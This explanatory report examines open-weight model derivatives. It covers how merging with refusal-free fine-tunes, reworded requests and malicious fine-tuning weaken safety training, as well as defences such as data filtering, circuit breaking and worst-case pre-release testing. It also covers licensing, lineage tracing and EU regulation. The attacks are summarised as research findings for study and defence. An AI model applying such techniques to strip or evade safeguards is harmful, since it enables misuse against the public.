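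Ma and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 120 merges, starting from three safety-trained models released in 2024: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They merged each model with either a maths fine-tune or a version with its refusals removed, using four merging methods at five strengths. An answer counted as harmful only if two automatic judges both rated it harmful.

The added model mattered far more than the merging method. Averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other. Adding the version without refusals raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen answered from 20 per cent to as much as 61, and Llama's from 17 to 54. Stronger merges did more damage. At the lowest strength, Qwen answered 26 per cent, so merging with an unsafe model does not always remove all of the safety training.

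The maths fine-tune seemed to make Qwen and Llama safer, but Ma and colleagues traced most of that improvement to the way the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral had weaker safety training to begin with. It answered 48 per cent of the requests before any merging, and both kinds of merge made it less safe.

Testing with fixed prompts can also make a merge look safer than it is. One maths merge of Qwen answered about 10 per cent of harmful requests when the team asked directly. When they reworded the requests to get around refusals, Qwen's maths merges answered 66 to 76 per cent, compared with 22 to 24 per cent for Llama's. Merging did not necessarily cause this weakness. A merge of Gemma 2 9B answered 2 per cent of direct requests and 60 per cent of reworded ones, but the original model answered 64 per cent of those.

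Someone who merges models from the Hub may not notice that one of them does not refuse harmful requests. Hitit and colleagues merged public fine-tunes at random, and several of those fine-tunes lacked refusals. Ma and colleagues also cite studies in which an attacker planted a hidden weakness in a model that other people would later merge.

### Methods that preserve or restore refusals

Choudhary and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which only one of the fine-tunes had learned to refuse consistently. They merged a version of Gemma 3 1B trained to grade how harmful medical prompts are with each of their two refusing versions. One refusing version was trained on about 262,000 refusal examples and the other on 9,000, the same number used to train the grading model. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

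| Model | 262,000 refusal examples | 9,000 refusal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing parent | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Linear average | 81.1 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 81.2 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3 | 29.2 |

With the larger set, every method preserved most of the refusals. The refusing model's weights had changed four to five times as much as the grading model's, so its changes dominated the merge. With equal training sets, the methods differed much more, and DARE-TIES went from best to worst. Only TIES kept a fairly high refusal rate in both cases.

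The merges in the first experiment had high refusal rates, but they also refused 19 to 27 per cent of harmless prompts, while the original Gemma refused about 7 per cent. They graded at most 12.9 per cent of the medical prompts correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the grading model. The study covers one small model and one pair of skills, so its ranking of methods may not hold for other models or skills.

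The four methods probably gave similar results in Ma's experiment because the starting model already had the safety training, and the methods differed only in how they added the other model's changes. In Choudhary's experiment, most of the refusal training was one of the changes being merged, so each method could shrink or partly discard it.

Some newer methods try to protect refusals directly. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025), Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues merged medical and financial versions of Llama 3 with the weight changes from safety training. The merged models were much safer and lost little or none of their specialist ability.

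Ma and colleagues built a merging method that filters out the part of an added model's changes that affects refusals. The table shows the percentage of the 400 harmful requests that each model answered when the added model had no refusals.

| Starting model | Before merging | Ordinary merge | Merge with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.5 | 46.0 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0 | 30.7 | 18.0 |
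| Mistral 7B | 48.3 | 59.0 | 48.0 |

Scores on school maths problems stayed within two points of those from the ordinary merge. SafeMERGE, an earlier method that blocks changes to whole layers, did as well as the team's filter in a direct comparison. However, the team had built the filter from a closely related model without refusals, which made the task easier. The filter did not reduce the smaller damage from the harmless instruction data. It also failed on a model whose maker had removed the refusals in a different way. Qwen answered 47 per cent of the requests after an ordinary merge with that model and 45 per cent after a filtered one.

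Restoring refusals can also make a model too cautious. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that its method kept merged models close to a safety-trained parent without copying that parent's worst behaviors, such as refusing to discuss protests at all. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that the arithmetic used to make a model safer can also make it less safe.

### Derivatives published without refusals

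Many people remove refusals deliberately. The most recent count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The team searched the Hub for descriptive keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected about 30 per cent as irrelevant.

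The rest were 3,471 original models with weakened or removed safety training, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. The originals, copies and merges together made up about 0.6 per cent of the roughly 2 million models on the Hub in 2025.

10a Labs cites two 2025 studies with totals of the same order of magnitude. Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 such models, and Lin and colleagues identified about 11,000 with a method that started from a small set of known examples. The three teams used different methods, so their totals do not show how fast the number of these models is growing.

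Growth within the 10a Labs data is clearer. People published about 89 new originals a month until late 2025, when new software made the work much easier, and about 338 a month after that. The share of new uploads built on Chinese models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has stayed near half since. Most of these parent models were Qwen models, which matches the wider shift towards Qwen among people who make derivatives.

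These totals depend on how people describe their models. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not test whether each model answers harmful requests. Sokhansanj tested some and found they complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. Ma and colleagues found one public model whose maker had supposedly removed its refusals, but it answered 21 per cent of harmful requests, almost the same share as the original model.

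Compressed copies spread these models much further. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but the distribution is very uneven. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals had fewer than two each.

The originals and the copies mostly come from different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published originals, and only 24 per cent of them had also published copies. Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the copies. One of the three had converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were models without refusals. Because copies sit in separate accounts and on other sites, a model can remain available after its maker's page has gone.

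10a Labs counted these models but not their downloads, so its figures don't measure how many people use them. It also found 1,643 public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such a model. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The largest group, 37 per cent, were general chatbots. 10a Labs classed 25 per cent of the projects as openly malicious, because their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the other 75 per cent as ambiguous, though GPT-5 or a similar classifier cannot determine what users intend.

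### Filtering the pretraining data

If a model never learns dangerous facts, an attacker cannot recover them by removing its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on all the data and others on a version without text related to biological threats.

The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of relevant words. More than 90 per cent of documents had fewer than two and were cleared immediately. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document. In the lighter version, a small language model read the flagged documents from the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

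The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models' knowledge of it stayed low through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either.

However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of what the models saw in pretraining, and the attack took 17 hours on two GPUs. A well-funded attacker could train for much longer. The benchmark also measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to create one. Choosing the longest answer every time scored 46 per cent on the original four-option questions, so the team used versions that were less vulnerable to such shortcuts.

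Filtering failed when the prompt included a passage with the missing information, which filtered models could use as well as unfiltered ones could. A model with a search tool might therefore get around the filter, though O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the passage may not need the model. Filtering also does little to prevent harms that need no rare knowledge, such as harassment.

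There is some evidence from a larger model, but it is hard to compare. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for its open-weight model gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. With refusals disabled, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. This suggests that partial filtering achieves little, but it does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, since halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a model that size may be able to infer more of what a filter removed.

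### Training a model to withstand tampering

Other defences try to make safety training itself harder to undo. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest in earlier comparisons, trains a model so that harmful material, but not harmless material, disrupts its internal calculations. O'Brien and colleagues found that it suppressed dangerous biology about as well as filtering did when nobody had altered the model. It also worked when the prompt contained the answer, whereas filtering did not.

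Fine-tuning defeated circuit breaking, even when the fine-tuning text was unrelated. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, because users could remove the safeguard by accident when adapting the model to a new task. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected against several attacks better than either method alone, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the information in the prompt.

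O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the dangerous topics to the training data. It hardly helped, and sometimes the models' scores on those topics went up. The team suspects the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

Work from 2026 mostly confirms that defences against malicious fine-tuning are limited. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that current safeguards make models safer by default but don't remove the harmful knowledge from pretraining, so attackers can reach it without any fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) concluded that the defences weaken as training continues.

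Developers' claims about these defences have also been hard to compare, because each team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) uses a common set of tests to apply nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. It covers harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks. Success in a developer's own tests should therefore be treated as weak evidence until the defence has also passed a shared test.

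### Testing a worst-case fine-tune before release

A developer can also assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and measure how dangerous the result would be. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role and applied OpenAI's own training methods to the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

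The refusals were very easy to remove. The altered model refused close to 0 per cent of unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

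Training for cyberattacks improved performance very little. Scores on professional-level hacking contests rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In simulated networks, where tasks required a series of linked steps, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute the failures more to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, than to a lack of specialist knowledge.

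OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from existing open models, and released it. The comparison probably overstated the added risk somewhat, because the team had not given rival open models the same extra training. But OpenAI may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve. It used limited training data and simple tools, and it did not try further pretraining to restore the biology knowledge that had been filtered out.

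This kind of test does not protect a model, and its result can go out of date because people can apply better fine-tuning methods years later to weights the developer can no longer withdraw. If each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small increases in risk could lead to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute level of risk.

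## What can developers and hosting sites still control after release?

A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and nobody can supervise a model running on someone's own computer. But developers can choose what to release and set legal terms in a licence, hosting sites can remove files, and companies that run models for customers can refuse requests. Licence terms are often not passed on as people build on a model, and enforcing them requires knowing which model a derivative came from.

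### Before release

A developer can affect every copy of a model only through decisions it makes before release. It can keep the weights private, publish only a smaller model, or offer an API first, as Moonshot did for twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. During those days, Moonshot could see how customers used the model and could change or withdraw it. A developer can also build safeguards into the weights, although fine-tuning weakens most of them. If it later publishes a safer version, people can keep using the old one.

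A developer can also prepare for disputes about who copied whom. It can add a watermark, either by hiding a signal in the weights or by training the model to give unusual responses to certain inputs. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, warn that fine-tuning can damage both kinds. The developer can also fingerprint the finished model without altering it, by recording how it responds to chosen inputs and later checking whether a suspected copy responds the same way. It can also keep the weights from the very start of training, which an outsider would not have.

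### What a licence can enforce

Many models have no licence. The technology analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found no licence on almost 70 per cent of Hub models in May 2026. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found licences on almost 650,000 of 1.7 million models, which leaves about 62 per cent without one. Someone who builds on an unlicensed model has no written permission to do so.

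Popular models do better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the Hub in January 2026. They found a licence for 85 per cent, but only 21.2 per cent referred to an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Another 19.2 per cent were Qwen models, for which Alibaba has published a usage policy. The team did not count that policy because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including Qwen would have raised the share to about 40 per cent.

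Chae and colleagues give several reasons why these policies are hard to enforce. Developers often just link to the policy, and US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users had no clear notice of and never accepted. A licence such as Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, which leaves little room for a separate policy that takes some of those rights away. Copyright may not protect weights at all, since it requires a human author, but there is no settled precedent on this.

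A gated download can secure consent only from people who go through the gate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss family of models whose Hub pages record each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy before the download starts. The weights are under Apache 2.0, so anyone who downloads them may pass them on to people who haven't agreed to the policy.

A licence's wording can also leave its scope unclear. The modified MIT licence for Kimi K2, for example, requires large commercial products to display the model's name. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked whether this requirement applies to a company that uses Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trains its own model on that data. Duan also asked how anyone would count monthly users, since the licence lets recipients license the model to others.

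Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms, and the best known, the GPL, also requires them to share the source code. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* that someone can still take a GPL-licensed model and keep their version closed without breaking any terms. The GPL was written for software and does not define activities such as fine-tuning. It also does not count running a program as an online service as distribution, so a company could sell access to its modified model through an API and never publish the weights. A related licence, the AGPL, does cover online services.

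*Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) sorts licensing problems on the Hub into three types. A publisher may choose a licence meant for software or creative works, break or contradict copyleft terms, or combine materials whose licences conflict. MixLoRA, an example from the earlier paper, has an Apache 2.0 licence, but its makers fine-tuned it from Llama 2, which has Meta's own licence, on a dataset whose terms forbid commercial use. A company that reads only the Apache label could miss both sets of restrictions.

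The 2025 paper's presentation also lists three objections to its own position: copyright may not cover models, people may never have agreed to the terms, and a distilled model may not count as a derivative because it learns only from another model's output. The last objection matters for Llama 3, whose original licence forbade using its output to improve other language models. Even if that term is binding, Meta would struggle to detect a breach, because training text need not carry any mark of its source.

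### Following the terms into software

Some derivatives drop their parent's licence restrictions. Laufer and colleagues found models under the MIT licence whose parents had a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, but some Gemma derivatives are also released under other licences.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from models into the software that uses them. In April 2025 they collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that load any of 9,112 popular models, and found 6,999 of those models in 136,375 projects. They identified the licences in each project with a scanner, then used their own software to check them against the model's licence.

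Under their rules, two licences conflict when one requires something that the other forbids. The rules also require software that uses a model with an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's, to include the model's original terms. The team repeated the check with two existing sets of rules, one from an EU licensing tool and one from an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of links with a conflict.

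| Link | Links checked | Jewitt's rules | EU rules | Jiang's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to software | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to software | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The breach rate for software therefore ranges from 1.1 to 35.5 per cent, depending on which rules are applied. Under Jewitt's rules, 85 per cent of the conflicts involve a model with an AI-specific licence in a project with a permissive software licence. Without these cases, the rate would fall to 5.3 per cent.

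Whether that pattern is a breach is debatable. A programmer can put their own code under the MIT licence without claiming that the licence covers the model. If the program only downloads Llama from the Hub onto the user's computer, the programmer is not distributing Llama. The 35.5 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that people who reuse the software may never see the model's terms than that this many projects break the law. Jewitt's team estimates that developers could fix 86.4 per cent of the conflicts by choosing another licence for their software.

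Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache still require people to pass on the licence text and copyright notices, and a second audit found that they often don't. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,724 chains in which a dataset, a model and an application all had permissive labels. Only 4.2 per cent of the 4,077 models included the full licence text, and 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the 16,408 applications, 74.2 per cent had both. Among applications that used a model with complete documents, only 5.75 per cent kept the model's notice.

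The team argues that a licence label without the licence text could leave users with no valid permission. This risk seems small when the model's owner chose the label, because the owner would have to sue people for relying on the owner's own label. The risk is greater when someone else applied it, such as a fine-tuner who had no right to relicense the parent model.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) reports at least one licence conflict in 52 per cent of the supply chains behind software that uses language models. Many of these conflicts come from missing licences rather than contradictory ones. The most common conflict between models and datasets, accounting for about a quarter of them, was an Apache-licensed model trained on a dataset with no licence. Most conflicts between models and their parent models involved permissive and AI-specific licences that differ on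 matters such as attribution and patents.

### Finding an undisclosed parent

To enforce a licence, a developer first has to know that a model is a derivative. Lineage on the Hub is self-reported, and about a third of the Hub's models had no model card in 2025. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that the Hub has no way to check reported lineage.

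Sometimes a model's behaviour reveals which model it was derived from. In 2024, a small team with members from Stanford released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, as its own work. Developers in Beijing showed that it closely matched their open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Llama3-V could even read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, which the Beijing team had trained its model to do with unpublished data, and the two models made similar mistakes. Two of Llama3-V's makers apologised, and the team withdrew the model.

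The weights usually give stronger evidence, because a fine-tune stays close to its parent. For two models with the same architecture, a tool can calculate the distance

d(i, j) = ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖

and link the closest models into a tree. Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small families of models that they had made themselves, and it found every parent–child link. But the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, so it cannot tell which is the parent. MoTHer, a 2025 method by Horwitz and colleagues, gets the direction from the shape of each model's distribution of weights, in particular from how common extreme values are.

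Methods that trace a model's origin by comparing it with other models are hard to apply to the whole Hugging Face Hub. Two million models form about 2 trillion pairs, so a tool would first have to sort models by size and architecture. Someone can also prune or retrain a copy to hide where it came from.

Shang and colleagues designed a test for a dispute over a single pair. It takes the weights of the claimed parent (θ_P), those of the suspected child (θ_C), and the parent's weights at the start of training (θ₀), and builds a third model:

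θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

The third model represents what fine-tuning changed. The examiner gives all three models the same test inputs and turns each model's responses into a list of numbers. If the claim is true, the child's list and the third model's list should add up to roughly the parent's list.

Shang and colleagues report that the test works for language models and image generators, even when someone tries to disguise a copy or falsely claims to have made a model's parent. But a trusted examiner with access to both models' weights has to run it, and the owner of a closed product might hand over its weights only under legal pressure. The paper also presents a match as necessary for a parent–child relationship, so a match alone does not prove one.

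Ogawa's team developed a method that doesn't need the weights, only the probabilities a model assigns to given answers. Many services that run models can report these. The method compares how well two models predict example answers for different tasks. For a possible parent f and child m, the improvement on task τ is

δ_τ(f → m) = average of (S_m − S_f) over the examples

where S is a model's average log-probability per token of the answer. If f is the parent, m should have improved on the one task it was fine-tuned for and stayed the same on the rest. The score for each possible link is therefore

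s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest improvements, and δ_min is the lowest value.

Suppose a developer trains an original model R on maths to make P, and then trains P on summaries to make C. Another developer trains R on translation, and someone averages the result with P to make a merge M, which keeps half of each skill. The improvements could look like this:

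| Possible link | Maths | Summaries | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P → C (true) | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| R → C (skips a generation) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C → P (wrong direction) | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| P → M (true, but M is a merge) | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| R → M (skips a generation) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The method correctly picks P as C's parent. For the merge M, P scores no higher than R, because averaging gave M a new skill but removed half of P's. Ogawa and colleagues exclude merges for a more basic reason: their trees allow each model only one parent.

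They tested the method on the same 25 families, each with seven or nine models. In the smaller families, random guessing would find the right parent about one time in six. The table gives the share of parents identified correctly. The similarity method links models that predict the same next words. TRACE-Set is a simpler version of the team's method.

| Method | With the actual training examples | With similar examples |
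|---|---|---|
| Assume every model comes directly from the original | 32% | 32% |
| Similarity of outputs | 62% | 51% |
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge, the main method | 74% | 56% |

An outsider seldom has the actual training examples. With similar examples instead, the main method beat the similarity method by only five points, and its accuracy varied by about 21 points between families. For families built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it identified 23 per cent of parents, which is worse than assuming that every model came directly from the original.

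The tests were also easier than a real investigation. The team knew the original model and every task used in training, and all the models in each family were available. People delete models from the Hub, and the method would then assign a deleted model's children to the wrong parent. The method is therefore useful for finding suspects but too weak to settle a dispute by itself.

Better lineage data would also help people check licences. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes using fingerprints to fill in missing details about models. It also lists licence changes that should raise an alarm, such as a permissive licence on a model derived from a copyleft one, though it notes that the law on applying these software licences to AI models is still unsettled.

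### The hosting site

A hosting site can act faster than a court and does not have to prove who owns a model. Hugging Face's content policy forbids, among other things, illegal material, malware, harassment and sexual content made without the subject's consent. Its staff can ask a publisher to change a page, restrict access to it or remove it. The site does not ban every model that answers harmful requests, as the 10a Labs count showed. Publishers can also gate their own models, but another user can republish the files without the gate.

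Hugging Face has also enforced other people's licences. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how it removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. For one of these, a fine-tuned singing model, staff cited the licence of a project it was built on, which contained a custom statement against political use. Hugging Face at first redacted the public record of the removal request. After journalists reported on a draft of the study, it restored part of the record and said that the rightsholder had made the request.

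In this case a licence term did carry over from parent to derivative, because somebody complained and the host agreed to act. The host did not have to prove in court that the term was valid. A rule in one component of a model was enough to get political content removed, even though few users would have noticed the rule.

Removing a model's page from a hosting site leaves existing copies in place. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had made by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board. People had already downloaded it, and copies remained available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive. Models derived from a removed model can also remain available, as the merges made from Marcoroni-7B-v3 did.

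The Hub's rules may soon depend on a new owner. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for 12.93 billion dollars and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web. Nvidia sells the processors that most developers use. It also publishes its own Nemotron models, so it would own the main site that distributes its competitors' models. That promise does not settle how the site will moderate content, rank search results or handle complaints about those competitors.

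### Companies that run models for others

A company that runs an open-weight model for customers has much the same control over requests and accounts as the developer of a closed model. The original developer does not have this control, but it can try to influence the company through the licence. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence requires large hosting businesses to enter into a separate agreement, and Moonshot can negotiate conditions in it.

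This control matters most for the largest models, because few people can run them at home. Storing Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights in memory would require at least twenty processors with 80 GB each, so most people who want to use the model have to go through a company that runs it. But if one company refuses a customer, another may accept them, and each company sees only its own customers' requests.

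Customers of these companies also have to trust what they are told about which model they are getting. A business that pays for a fine-tune of a particular parent may have only API access to the result. Ogawa and colleagues suggest that such customers could use their method to check which parent was used, and the customer may well have the training examples the method needs to work best.

### The user's own machine

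Even this control is lost when people run smaller models offline on their own computers, because no company can see their prompts or close their accounts. If the developer supplied a separate program to filter harmful answers, users can choose not to run it.

A developer who learns of misuse can declare the user's licence terminated, but the model will still work. Other people can usually respond only when the user does something they can see, such as publishing a derivative, selling a product or sending someone a fraudulent message.

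## What do governments require, and should the most capable weights be released?

The European Union requires developers of large AI models to document them and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models are among the most powerful, and almost nobody who fine-tunes or merges a model has any of these duties. In the United States, the Trump administration considered measures against Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, but held back after technology companies objected. The hardest question is whether to release the weights of models capable enough to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, which makes them more useful but leaves less time to prepare for misuse.

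### The EU's rules for developers

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

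The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about 10²³ of them. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which means it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

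| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
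| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers exempted open-source models from the first three duties partly because outsiders can already learn a lot from published weights and instructions. But these don't show what data the developer trained the model on, so the two duties about data still apply.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission can also request documents, run its own evaluations and demand changes. On 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 went to companies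 that had not published a detailed summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights with information about the model's design and use, and must not charge for the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify a licence, and the table applies them to some of the licences for open-weight models. The guidelines do not name these licences, so the last column is an inference.

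| Licence | Relevant term | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Users must keep the notices | Yes |
| First LLaMA | Research use only | No |
| Llama 3 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need separate permission | No |
| Kimi K2 | Large commercial products must display the model's name | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | No |

It is unclear whether Kimi K2's licence qualifies, because the Commission allows a licence to require attribution but objects to restrictions that start at a certain number of users. The Commission also allows proportionate limits on dangerous uses, so a licence that forbids building weapons could qualify.

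A developer may check who is downloading a model, but the Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. A company that asked for contact details on the Hub and used them for marketing could therefore lose the exemption.

Models with systemic risk lose the exemption whatever their licence. For many language models, the Commission estimates training compute as

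C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Counting only the 104 billion weights that are active at each step, Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens. One of the Commission's own examples is a model with just 600 million weights and 36 trillion training tokens, so K3.1 Pro has very probably passed the threshold.

The Act does not prohibit developers from publishing such a model, but some of its tools suit closed models better. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model from the market, but a recall would not remove copies people have already downloaded. Some of the AI Office's first requests concerned how developers monitor their models after release. The developer of an open-weight model can monitor its own API but not other people's copies.

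### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

The Act places these duties on a model's "provider", usually whoever developed it and put it on the EU market. A developer who uploads a model to the Hub is its provider, and Hugging Face is not. The Commission considers someone who modifies the model to be a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test compares the computation used for training:

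C(modification) > C(original) / 3

Someone who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

The adapters for financial data in *FinLoRA* show how far an ordinary project is from this threshold. Their parent, Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion weights and saw about 15 trillion tokens in training, so the formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The longest fine-tuning run took 16 hours on four graphics cards. If each card performed 50 trillion useful operations a second, the run used

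4 × 57,600 seconds × 5 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The threshold is about 20,000 times higher, and reaching it would cost more than $300,000 at the same rental prices. If the maker could not estimate the original figure and used the lower threshold for ordinary models, the run would still fall short by a factor of nearly 3,000.

A merge is even further from meeting the one-third test. Averaging two 8-billion-parameter models takes one addition and two multiplications per weight, or 24 billion operations in total, and none of them is training. The Commission does not explicitly apply the test to merges. It mentions them only when explaining how to calculate a model's cumulative training compute, which determines whether the model has systemic risk. That total must include the compute used to train the merged weights.

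That rule leaves unclear how to count pretraining shared by two merged fine-tunes. Llama 3.1 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If someone merged two of its fine-tunes and counted the pretraining twice, the total would be 1.26 × 10²⁵, enough for a presumption of systemic risk. Counting it once, which keeps the merge below the threshold, makes more sense because the pretraining happened only once and averaging two fine-tunes does not double their abilities.

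The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that people who modify models become providers only in exceptional cases. The most likely candidate is a company that continues pretraining on trillions of tokens. Even that company has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case it takes on all the duties for such models. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude many hobbyists, however much computing power they use.

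A test based on computation can miss changes that affect safety but need little computation. OpenAI's researchers reduced gpt-oss's refusals to almost zero, and independent developers have published thousands of models without refusals. Such a change could affect systemic risk, the Commission's underlying criterion, while using a tiny fraction of the computation threshold in its practical test. However, the Commission promises to assess each case individually.

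The Commission set the threshold partly because an original developer could not reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the systemic risk. This suggests that the developer is responsible for foreseeing smaller ones and considering them before release, for example by testing a worst-case fine-tune as OpenAI did. But this reasoning applies only to models with systemic risk. If somebody removes the refusals from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, the Act's rules for general-purpose models will usually not require anyone to assess the result.

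### The US debate over Chinese models

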